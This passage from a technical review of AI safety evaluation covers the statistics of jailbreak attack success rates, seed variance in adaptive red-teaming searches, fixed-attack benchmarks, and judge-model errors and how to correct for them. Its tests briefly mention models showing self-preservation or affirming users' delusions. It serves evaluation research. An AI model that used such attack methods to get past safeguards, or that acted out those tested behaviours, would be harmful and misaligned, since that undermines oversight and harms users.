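| 100% on one request in 20, zero on the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes for a target with a 5% average, whose rate at 50 attempts must lie between 5% and 92%. The rate is highest when the risk is spread evenly. A single-attempt test cannot distinguish these targets, and they are equally risky for a user who asks once. The evenly spread target is far less safe when someone is willing to try 50 times. It is probably also harder to fix, because the bottom target's developer only has to deal with a few requests.

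More attempts can also reverse a ranking. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two automated attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher rate by 15 attempts. A ranking of attacks, or of targets, therefore applies only to the number of attempts at which it was measured.

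*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that keeping the best attempt also gives the judge more chances to wrongly count an attack as a success. Suppose a target never does anything harmful, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. A test with one attempt per request would report a success rate of 1%, and a test with 50 attempts would report 39% if the mistakes are independent. The paper recommends that people check the flagged responses, especially for attacks that make many attempts.

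### Predicting the rate for more attempts

Making 1,000 attempts at every request takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict the result from fewer. The simplest method uses each request's observed success rate to calculate the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed, which gives zero for any request on which no attempt has succeeded yet. If attempts at a request work one time in 200, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts will all fail. The method would then predict no successes in 1,000 attempts, although at least one is almost certain.

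Feng and colleagues instead assume that *p* follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They choose the parameters that best fit the number of successes on each request. This allows for requests that have had no successes but still have a small chance of one. For large *N*, the share of requests that still hold out shrinks in proportion to *N*^−α. After *n* actual attempts per request, the prediction is:

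predicted rate at *N* = 1 − (1 − rate at *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

A small α means many requests have a success probability very close to zero, so the attack success rate rises slowly with more attempts. If an attack succeeds on 80% of requests within 100 attempts, the formula predicts 94% at 1,000 attempts when α is 0.5 and 87% when α is 0.2.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 requests from HarmBench, with 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. Their worst prediction was 6 points too low. They also estimated how many attempts an attack would need to reach a 95% success rate. They predicted 466 for one attack, which took 484, and 382 for another, which took 320.

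The power law *N*^−α is surprising because, for any single request, the chance that every attempt has failed falls much faster, by a constant factor with each attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the difference. Easy requests succeed early and the remaining ones are increasingly hard, so the average chance of failure across requests falls more slowly than the chance for any one request. The average follows a power law only if enough requests have very low success probabilities. Llama 3 8B had too few of these requests, and its average did not follow a power law.

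Many researchers extrapolate by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the success rate and the number of attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that this sometimes predicts success rates above 100%. The points on the line are not independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and the early part of the curve may have a different slope from the rest. Kazdan and colleagues also fit a beta distribution and give each new attempt to the request with the fewest successes so far. The success rate after many attempts depends almost entirely on requests where attempts rarely succeed, so further attempts are most useful on those requests, rather than on the ones with middling success rates that matter most when estimating an average.

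These predictions become less reliable the further they go beyond the data. Under a beta distribution, every request has some chance of success, so the predicted rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. But for the middle target in the table above, the true rate levels off at 50%. Kazdan and colleagues checked their predictions against 10,000 attempts per request, which is too few to measure probabilities below about one in 10,000. They note that the leading AI companies need predictions for several orders of magnitude more attempts.

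All these formulas assume *p* stays the same across attempts, which is a more basic problem for adaptive red-teaming. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that adapt to the target's earlier replies. *p* may rise, for example, when Petri's generator rolls back a conversation and tries a softer version. It can also fall in real use if a provider notices and blocks a stream of nearly identical requests. A success rate from an adaptive search therefore applies to the budget the search had, and evaluators have no general formula for converting it to another budget.

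### When two success rates can be compared

Many published comparisons of attack success rates are unsound because the rates estimate different things, according to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, which would be unfair no matter how many patients took part.

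They set out two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The estimands must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its estimand. To define the estimand, they use a *probabilistic threat model* with three parts:

- the success criteria, which determine whether a response to a given request really counts as undesirable
- the goal distribution, which is the population of harmful requests that the test is supposed to represent
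- the conditions, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, including the method of attack

An evaluator has no direct access to the success criteria or the population of requests, and so approximates them with a judge and a list of prompts. The evaluator also has to choose how to combine several attempts into one result per request, and this choice alone can make two attack success rates incomparable.

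In one published comparison, a new attack succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31%. The new attack collected 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the older attack got a single response. With 392 tries, even a request with a 1% chance per try would succeed at least once 98% of the time. The older attack might have done much better with as many tries.

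The same research had concluded that some sampling settings, such as a higher temperature, make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this by sending the same 100 requests to Llama 2 chat models under the original 49 settings and two higher temperatures, collecting 49 responses to each request under each setting. For the 13-billion-parameter model, attacks succeeded in about 20% of individual responses except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature.

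This is because, at higher temperatures, *p* fell for many requests but rose from practically zero to a small chance for many others. The average barely changed, but the risk spread over more requests, as in the top row of the table above. The settings therefore made the model more vulnerable to repeated attempts, but mostly not to a single one.

Chouldechova and colleagues then asked how much sophisticated attacks add to plain repetition. An earlier study of 17 attacks had allowed each attack about 50 attempts per request but had tried each unmodified request only once. When Chouldechova's team sent each unmodified request to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, 83% succeeded at least once. In the earlier study, the best attack had scored 88% on this model, and most had scored below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but new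 attacks clearly need to beat repetition with the same number of attempts.

Some papers use "top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one of several attacks works, while others use it for the success rate of the best single attack. If two attacks each work on a different half of the requests, the "top-1" rate is 100% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

Comparing attack success rates requires prompts that represent the intended population, as well as comparable estimands. The 160 "harmful" requests in the study of 17 attacks included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules for one request and clearly would not for two, and that the other seven were borderline. The earlier study reported success rates above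 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented them as a failure to enforce the policy.

These conditions apply when someone turns red-teaming results into a rate and compares it with another rate. Red-teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour doesn't need to meet them.

### Three searches for each Gemma model

An adaptive search can produce a different score each time it runs, even against an unchanged target. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran one on four generations of Google's open Gemma models. The search divides possible attacks into 288 types, repeatedly varies the attacks it has found, and keeps the one of each type that a small judge model scores highest. The attack success rate is the share of the attacks kept at the end that the judge labels successful.

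Mitra ran the search with three random seeds per model. The first version of the paper counted an attack as successful whenever the target did not refuse. The November 2026 revision also requires the response to be harmful. The table shows both measures and the result of sending 400 HarmBench requests once each without any search.

| Model | Harmful responses, average ± standard deviation | Non-refusals | Harmful responses without a search |
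|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3% ± 3.7 | 59.4% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 19.0% ± 10.6 | 45.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% ± 1.3 | 68.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% ± 4.2 | 33.9% | 4.6% |

The new definition cut the rates to between a half and about a third of their earlier values, although the models had not changed. Mitra had changed the threat model's success criteria and therefore the estimand. The order of the models stayed the same, but some detailed findings changed. The first version had reported a 100% success rate on copyright requests for every generation, while the new figures range from 16% to 34%.

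The standard deviations show how much the result depends on the seed. For Gemma 2, the three searches gave rates from 9.7% to 30.6%. A 95% interval for the average, using the *t* multiplier for three results, is 19% ± 26 points, so the data hardly limit the true average. Success rates within single categories varied even more. For Gemma 4, the rate on copyright requests was 2.8% with two of the seeds and 69.4% with the third.

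Every search on Gemma 3 found a higher rate than every search on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, which suggests that safety got worse and then improved. But three seeds per model are too few to establish this at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Only two of the 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three separate the groups completely, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 2/20, or 0.10. The first version reported values of about 0.03, but these came from a programming error, and Mitra withdrew them. With four seeds per model, the smallest possible value would be 2/70, or about 0.03.

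The 400 plain requests provide stronger statistical evidence than the searches. The difference between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 is 6.1 points, about three times its standard error if the requests are independent. A fixed list can therefore be better than a few runs of a powerful search for finding out whether a new model is worse than the old one. The search instead tests what a persistent attacker could find.

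The results of adaptive red-teaming also depend heavily on the target model. When Mitra replayed the attacks found for one generation on the others, only 1.4% to 7.9% produced harmful responses. A comparison between models therefore assumes the search worked equally well against each of them. If it worked less well against Gemma 4, that model would look safer than it is.

### Requiring ten harmful verdicts

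Some researchers respond to this instability by making success harder to achieve. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied four attacks on five open models, with five random seeds for each attack. For most configurations, the success rate differed by up to 20 points between seeds, and in one case by 50.

These figures come from a test with 10 prompts, so one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 points. An appendix calculates confidence intervals as if there were 1,000 prompts. If every prompt had a 50% chance of success, the highest and lowest rates across five seeds would typically differ by about 37 points by chance. A spread of 20 points is therefore unsurprising, and it would probably be much smaller in a larger test.

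The researchers propose counting an attack as successful only if the judge labels it harmful *k* times in a row. Requiring ten consecutive harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rates by 12 to 24 points. They conclude that single verdicts inflate success rates and that an unbiased estimate requires more than five.

This conclusion confuses noise with the quantity being estimated. If *p* is now the probability of a harmful verdict on a given prompt, a single verdict per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average of *p*. Requiring all *k* verdicts to be harmful estimates the average of *p*^*k*, as the paper's appendix shows. For large *k*, this approaches the share of prompts that always get a harmful verdict. The next table compares the rules for two invented sets of prompts.

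| Rule for success | Every prompt has a 90% chance | 90% of prompts always succeed, 10% never do |
|---|---|---|
| At least one harmful verdict in ten | 100% | 90% |
| One harmful verdict from one try | 90% | 90% |
| Ten harmful verdicts in ten | 35% | 90% |

The last rule is useful for finding attacks that work reliably, but it is poor at reducing noise in the judge's verdicts because a single mistaken "safe" verdict overrides nine correct ones. If the judge recognises a harmful response 95% of the time, this rule would miss 40% of harmful responses, while a majority vote would catch nearly all of them.

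The judge's randomness seems to have caused the whole drop. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, the rates for one verdict and ten verdicts were identical. Raising the temperature to 1 lowered the ten-verdict rates by 15 to 54 percentage points. For one attack, the rate fell from 86% to 32% with no change in the target or the prompts. Anyone who uses this rule therefore has to report both the number of verdicts and the judge's temperature.

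Attacks that needed ten harmful verdicts before the search accepted them scored 12 to 30 points higher in the later ten-verdict test than attacks that needed only one. Two papers could therefore use the same attack and report rates 30 points apart because of an acceptance rule that neither mentions. The attacks mostly kept the same ranking, so these choices affect absolute rates more than comparisons within one study.

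### Noise from prompts, software and budgets

Beyer and colleagues divide a jailbreak evaluation into three stages (the dataset, the attack algorithm and the judging of responses) and find avoidable noise in each. Commonly used datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some researchers test only 40 or 50 of them, often without explaining how they chose them. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 42% to 58%.

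At the second stage, small differences in software can matter as much as differences between models. The researchers ran one well-known attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using several reasonable setups, which differed in details such as the format that marks who is speaking and the model's numerical precision. The prompts, the attack and the model's training stayed the same. Success rates still ranged from 71% to 85%, and leaving out the system prompt lowered the rate to 47%.

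Papers also give attacks different budgets. Many report only the setting with the highest success rate, which makes an attack look powerful but computationally intensive, when it might do nearly as well with far fewer steps. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at the same budget or at the same success rate. The budget could be the number of queries, the computing time or the cost.

Most studies test the target model at temperature zero, although deployed chatbots usually give more varied answers. Researchers also use many different judges and seldom check whether those judges work on the unusual text that a new attack produces.

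The paper acknowledges that small datasets are cheaper, that they let university researchers test more ideas, and that 50 prompts are enough to detect a large effect. It also notes that other fields, such as image generation, have advanced quickly despite flawed measures. These are good arguments for small experiments meant to discover new attacks, but they are much weaker for decisions about particular models, where a 14-point difference due to software could put the same model above or below a limit.

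### Attacks fixed in advance

One way to remove the variation between searches is to finish searching before the test begins. MLCommons, the group behind AILuminate, does this in a benchmark it released in October 2026, described in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026).

MLCommons took 12 known attacks from research papers, practitioners and public submissions. For each attack, it tried a range of settings on about 15 development prompts and three models, and kept the settings with the highest success rates. It then applied the attacks to a separate set of 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. Every target receives the original requests and the attacked versions in single-turn conversations, and the attacks do not adapt to its replies. MLCommons excluded one attack from the results because the judge could not assess it properly.

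This design avoids several of the problems above. All targets are tested on the same prompts, so a lucky search cannot make one of them look worse. Each attacked prompt gets one response, so the score is an average and does not grow with the number of attempts. MLCommons also chose the settings using separate development prompts, which are not included in the success rates it reports.

The main result is the *resilience gap*, the share of responses that are safe on the original requests minus the share that are safe under attack. For the eight open models in the release, the average rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the gap was 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller gap as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between the versions.

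As with Petri's seed instructions, the overall rate depends on the mix of attacks. The two most effective kinds produced unsafe responses 35.7% and 32.8% of the time on average, while four others did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. The average also understates how often an attacker could succeed by trying all eleven kinds. In the extreme case where exactly one kind works on each request, the overall rate would be 9%, even though an attacker who tried them all would succeed every time.

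Fixing the attacks has other drawbacks. MLCommons chose the settings based on their success against three models, so they may not be the best ones against a newer target. One of those models, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the eight targets and had helped to generate one of the attacks, which may have exaggerated its gap. Fixed prompts also don't test what happens when an attacker responds to a refusal by trying something else. MLCommons keeps the prompts secret from everyone except authorised reviewers.

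The release has no margins of error. Maple and colleagues explain that these would cover sampling variation but not the judge's errors, which were larger than they had aimed for. Sampling variation alone is considerable. With 24 requests per kind of harm and eight models, the baseline rate of 1.56% for violent crime corresponds to three unsafe responses out of 192. The attacks add more responses but no new underlying requests. For one model and one kind of harm, 11 attacks on 24 requests give 264 responses, but if responses to versions of the same request had a correlation of 0.2, they would carry only as much information as 88 independent responses. MLCommons treats the release as a pilot in the sense of generalizability theory and plans to use the results to decide what to sample more widely next time.

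Three of the five larger models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the original requests. They may have recognised the attacks and refused, which would be real resistance to these particular prompts. But they may instead have failed to understand the altered requests, or the judge may have failed to understand their replies. The published results cannot distinguish these explanations. A model that was confused could still be vulnerable to an adaptive attacker, who would notice the confusion and rephrase the request.

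## Errors made by the judge model

Replacing the judge in SSP-Bench raised the average safety rate by 21 points, although the models' replies stayed the same. Between them, the two judges must have been wrong about at least a fifth of the replies, but the comparison doesn't show which judge made the mistakes.

A judge model can give the same transcript different scores on different readings. Two judges can each be consistent but disagree with each other, or they can agree and both be wrong. Evaluators can find inconsistency by repeating the judgment and disagreement by adding a second judge. To find shared mistakes, they need labels, usually from people, that they trust more than the judges' scores.

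### Judging the same transcript again

To check Bloom's consistency, Gupta and colleagues had several judge models score each transcript five times, in suites of 50. They put unique text in each prompt to stop the software from reusing stored work from an earlier reading. The Claude models were very consistent, and Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed a score. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially in tests of self-preservation and of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. They also varied more on transcripts with higher average scores, which are the ones that determine the elicitation rate.

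A judge's verdicts can change between identical runs even at temperature zero, though evaluators often use that setting and assume that the verdicts will repeat. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested this with aisev, an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool didn't set a temperature, so the provider used its default of 1.0. Some borderline items switched between pass and fail, with disagreement of up to about 50% over 20 identical runs. Setting the temperature to zero helped, but one or two of seven borderline items still flipped, even when the judge had to pick the most likely token every time. Because these items were borderline, the result doesn't show how many verdicts would flip in a whole suite. Newer Claude models, starting with Opus 4.7, no longer support the temperature setting.

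*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found the same problem in judges that choose the safer of two replies. It points out that a flipped verdict may be reasonable, because the judge may rate the replies about equally safe. It recommends averaging repeated judgments.

Random errors in both directions partly cancel in an average score, but they can bias an elicitation rate. Suppose that in a suite of 100 transcripts, 10 deserve a 7, 40 deserve a 6 and the rest deserve a 3. If the elicitation rate counts scores of 7 or higher, the correct rate is 10%. If the judge adds a point a quarter of the time and subtracts one a quarter of the time, about ten of the 6s become 7s, while only two or three of the 7s become 6s. The rate rises to about 17.5%, and the same error would recur in new suites with the same mix. Averaging five readings of each transcript and rounding the result would lower the rate to about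 12%.

### Why repeatability does not show accuracy

A judge model's scores can be repeatable without being accurate, as when it gives every transcript a 1. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) measured the two properties separately, using 30 responses that belonged to three known levels. A judge scored each response five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0 and 1.01 at temperature 1. The correlation between the average scores and the true levels was about 0.88 at every temperature, so lowering the temperature made the judge much more repeatable but no more accurate.

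Reliability statistics from educational testing can mislead about how accurate a judge model is. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points. A standard measure of how consistently the ten points rank the answers was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. The measure did not reveal that the judge had accepted 10.4% of the points missing from the answers, while rejecting only 0.1% of those present. In a simulation with the judge's error rate held fixed, changing only the set of answers moved the measure from 0.01 to 0.68.

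### When judges disagree

In Messing's study of the AILuminate safety benchmark, described earlier, three judges read 141 responses, with several wordings of the judging instructions. The table shows the largest sources of uncertainty in the average score, along with repetition:

| Source | Share of the variance of the average |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Item | 20.8% |
| Judge × item | 16.7% |
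| Judge × wording of the instructions | 12.4% |
| Repeated judgments | under 0.5% |

The judge × item component comes from judges disagreeing about particular responses, after accounting for how harsh each judge is overall. Messing suggests recalibrating or removing a judge whose average is far from the other judges' averages, and reviewing individual cases where the disagreement depends on the item. The three components that involve judges add up to 73%, and their total stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one judge.

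These shares depend on the design as well as on the judges. The item variance is divided by 141 and the repetition variance by a much larger number, so both affect a single verdict more than the table suggests. With four times as many items, the item share would fall and the judge share would rise. Three judges are too few to show how much judge models differ in general.

Judge models sometimes disagree because they apply different standards of what counts as safe. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges the same responses to 300 questions about regulated advice and automated decisions, and to 56 questions about more obvious harms such as violence. The judges agreed more closely on the obvious harms. On the advice and decision questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most responses unsafe because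 it objected to a model giving such advice at all. Clearer instructions could settle that disagreement, but adding judges would only average two different standards.

Raw agreement can be high despite such problems when nearly all verdicts are the same. Two judges that each label a random 95% of responses safe will agree 90.5% of the time. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore also used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When they translated the advice responses into five languages, one judge, Command-A, gave matching safety verdicts 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was 0.09.

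Averaging several judges' scores reduces the effect of any one judge's harshness, and *Audit tools of the trade* used three judges for this reason. Another method is to rotate the judges. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) shuffles the items and assigns the judges in turn, so that each judge scores an equal share. The differences in average harshness then cancel, and the evaluation needs no more judgments than with one judge. In a test on MT-Bench, five models judged one another, and three different models came first depending on the judge. With five judgments per question, a single judge picked a different winner from the full panel 51% of the time, compared with 20% for rotation. The panel's average is the standard of comparison here, so rotation cannot remove a bias that all five judges share.

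### Why more items cannot remove a judge's favouritism

The reliability ceiling described earlier exists because more items cannot correct a judge that is harsher on one target than on another. Anand derives it from the variance of the error in comparing targets. With *I* items, *J* judges and *R* repetitions:

error variance = V(target × item)/*I* + V(target × judge)/*J* + V(target × item × judge)/(*I* × *J*) + V(repetition)/(*I* × *J* × *R*)

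As the number of items grows, every error term except V(target × judge)/*J* approaches zero. With one judge, reliability therefore cannot exceed V(target)/(V(target) + V(target × judge)).

Suppose the targets' true elicitation rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, and the judge's favouritism towards particular targets has a standard deviation of 3 points. Reliability then cannot exceed 36/(36 + 9), or 0.8. In a comparison of two targets, the favouritism adds an error with a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. Even with a million rollouts each, the targets' scores would have to differ by about 8 points for the difference to be significant. Averaging in the scores of a second judge with independent favouritism of the same size would lower that threshold to about 6 points.

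In Anand's figures for MT-Bench, the number of questions needed rises quickly as reliability approaches its ceiling. With the benchmark's own judging instructions, a reliability of 0.75 takes 77 questions with one judge or 30 with two. A reliability of 0.78 takes 209 questions with one judge or 30 with three. One judge cannot reach 0.80 with any number of questions, because the ceiling for one judge is 0.798.

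Better instructions can raise the ceiling. On the same MT-Bench questions, the ceiling was only 0.623 with a generic rubric scored from 0 to 5. The benchmark's own method uses a 1–10 scale and gives the judge reference answers for some subjects. In a smaller experiment with 11 systems, asking the judge which of two answers was better raised the ceiling to 0.986. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so evaluators have to run each comparison in both orders.

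Anand's benchmarks do not test safety, so the ceilings may be higher or lower for safety scores, but the algebra is the same. An evaluator could use pairwise judging to find out which target is safer, but not whether either target stays under a 10% limit.

### Panels that make the same mistakes

Adding judges helps most when their errors are independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges err together when choosing the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general test of judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the effective-sample formula, 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

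The three judges did worse on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Their average accuracy was 71%, the correlation was 0.60, and a majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Adding three Gemini models and five small open models raised the effective number of judges to 3.1 and the majority's accuracy to 71%. But on RewardBench the larger panel was slightly less accurate than the original three, so greater independence did not always help.

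Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, because accurate judges will all appear wrong when the label is wrong. Suppose three judges each make independent mistakes on 4% of pairs, and 4% of the labels are also wrong. Each judge will appear about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed the correlation for ten judges built from small open models. Those judges were wrong so often that a few bad labels made little difference, so the check is weaker evidence about the stronger judges.

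*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another. Each correct label was based on the votes of 100 people, which makes it harder to dispute. Together, the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The task was not about safety, but the results show that models from different companies can agree on a wrong answer.

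### Checking a judge against people

Gupta and colleagues compared the scores from Bloom's judges with human scores on 40 transcripts that covered 12 behaviours. Claude Opus 4.1, the judge for the published benchmark, correlated with the human scores at 0.86, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second at 0.75. Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with people at the low and high ends of the scale, which is useful for a score based on a threshold of 7. The few large disagreements involved highly technical transcripts or borderline behaviour, and the researchers found no systematic error in them.

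This is good evidence that the judge can distinguish serious misbehaviour from none, but it does not show that an elicitation rate is accurate. The researchers used Spearman's correlation, which, like Kendall's τ, depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not reveal whether the judge scored every transcript too harshly. They also chose transcripts from across the scale, which makes a high correlation easier to get than in a suite where nearly every transcript should score 1 or 2.

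With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.93. Each behaviour had only three or four transcripts on average, too few to show how well the judge handles any one behaviour. Gupta and colleagues note that they refined the judging instructions by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which probably helped those two models do best.

### Why new items bring new mistakes

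Human labels show how accurate a judge is on the kinds of transcripts that were labelled. With a frozen suite, evaluators can learn which scenarios the judge gets wrong and correct its instructions, although a new target may still respond in unfamiliar ways. With a regenerated suite, the scenarios change too. For example, after earlier tests, evaluators may have instructed the judge to flag a target that says a user's delusion is true. A new scenario might involve a user asking for help with a budget that depends on the delusion, and the target could do harm without ever endorsing the belief. If the judge misses this harm in one suite, it will probably miss it in the next, so the scores will look stable despite the error.

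*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well judges cope with unfamiliar transcripts in red-teaming. The researchers used 100 harmful requests, four open models and five methods of attack, and collected 6,642 human-verified labels. People labelled only responses that a first judge had already flagged as harmful. They considered 1,437 of these harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78% of the first judge's flags were false alarms. (The paper attaches the two percentages to the wrong groups.)

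The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful, and found an average accuracy below 60%. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the responses. One judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Changing the threshold for a harmful verdict didn't solve the problem, because for some attacks the judges gave harmful and harmless responses similar scores. On some requests, nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict.

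The comparison with a coin flip applies to a difficult selection of responses. Another judge had already flagged every one, rightly or wrongly, so the test left out the plain refusals that judges usually recognise. On a balanced set like this, a judge that flagged everything would be right half the time. The four judges are also older, specialised classifiers, and current general-purpose models may do better. But an attack success rate counts flagged responses as successes, so the false alarms still matter.

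Judge errors matter most for attacks that make many attempts. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate ranked last after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first. Their correction removes false alarms but cannot account for harmful responses that the judge missed, because nobody labelled the unflagged responses.

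### Correcting for known error rates

A fuller correction uses two properties of the judge. Its *sensitivity* is the share of misbehaving rollouts that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of well-behaved rollouts that it leaves unflagged. The observed rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

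true rate = (observed + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of rollouts, the corrected rate of misbehaviour is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.03/0.85, which is about 3.5%. In 1,000 rollouts, about 35 would contain misbehaviour, and the judge would correctly flag 32 of them. It would also wrongly flag 48 of the other 965, so most of its flags would be mistakes. A target that never misbehaves would still score 5% on average, and would fail a 5% deployment limit about half the time.

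The same judge makes true rates above 33% look too low, because its misses then outnumber its false alarms. At 33%, the two balance. The judge also shrinks the difference between any two targets' observed rates by 15%, because each percentage point of real misbehaviour adds only 0.85 points to the observed rate.

### The human labels the correction needs

To estimate the judge's sensitivity, people have to identify a sample of transcripts that contain misbehaviour and check how many the judge flagged. To estimate its specificity, they have to do the same with well-behaved transcripts. Labelling only the flagged transcripts, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does, is not enough to estimate either.

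These estimates have errors of their own, so the interval for the corrected rate must include them. Lee and colleagues give this formula for large samples:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁]/(*a* + *b* − 1)²

Here *p* is the observed rate in *n* independent rollouts, *t* is the corrected rate, *a* is the sensitivity and *b* is the specificity. *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of transcripts that people have labelled as well-behaved and misbehaving. In the example above, with 300 rollouts and 100 labelled transcripts of each kind, the corrected rate is 3.5% ± 6 points, with a lower limit of zero. More rollouts alone could reduce the margin only to about ±5 points.

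When misbehaviour is rare, labels on well-behaved transcripts are the most useful, because *t*² is close to zero and (1 − *t*)² is close to one. In the example, raising *m*₀ to 1,000 would narrow the interval to about ±4 points, while labelling more misbehaving transcripts would hardly change it. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with around ten labels of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

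### When the correction fails

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so a weak judge magnifies every error in the estimates. If the judge flags good and bad transcripts equally often, the denominator is zero and the true rate can't be recovered from its verdicts. The result can also be negative. With the example judge, an observed rate of 3% gives −2.4%. A negative result usually means that the observed rate was low by chance or that the assumed specificity is wrong.

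When misbehaviour is rare, a small change in the judge's specificity can greatly affect the corrected rate. If specificity fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on a new suite, false alarms alone would produce the observed 8%, and the corrected rate would be zero. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the new suite contains more or fewer failures, provided that the judge's two error rates stay the same. Unfamiliar scenarios can change those rates, so evaluators need human labels from the new suite too.

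Comparisons fail when the judge's error rates differ between targets. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with biology questions that have known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B but scored 12.7 points lower on the judge's raw verdicts. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma: sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49, which made the wrong ranking look more certain.

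Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each target and reporting the difference between them. PPI++ was usually more stable in these tests. It starts with the human-labelled rate in a sample from one target, then adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's rates on the full set and on that sample. When the judge is poor, the fraction shrinks and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the lead was 14.9 points, with an interval of 6 to 24 that did not contain the true difference.

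An evaluator can avoid borrowed error rates altogether by having people label random samples of the flagged and unflagged transcripts from the suite itself:

true rate = flagged share × share of flags confirmed + unflagged share × share of failures missed

In the example, people would confirm about 40% of the flags and find misbehaviour in about 0.4% of the unflagged transcripts, which again gives a rate of 3.5%. Misses that rare are hard to measure. If people read 100 unflagged transcripts and find nothing wrong, the judge could still be missing failures in up to about 3% of all unflagged transcripts, and the true rate could be about 6% rather than 3.2%.

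## What to report before a score supports a deployment decision

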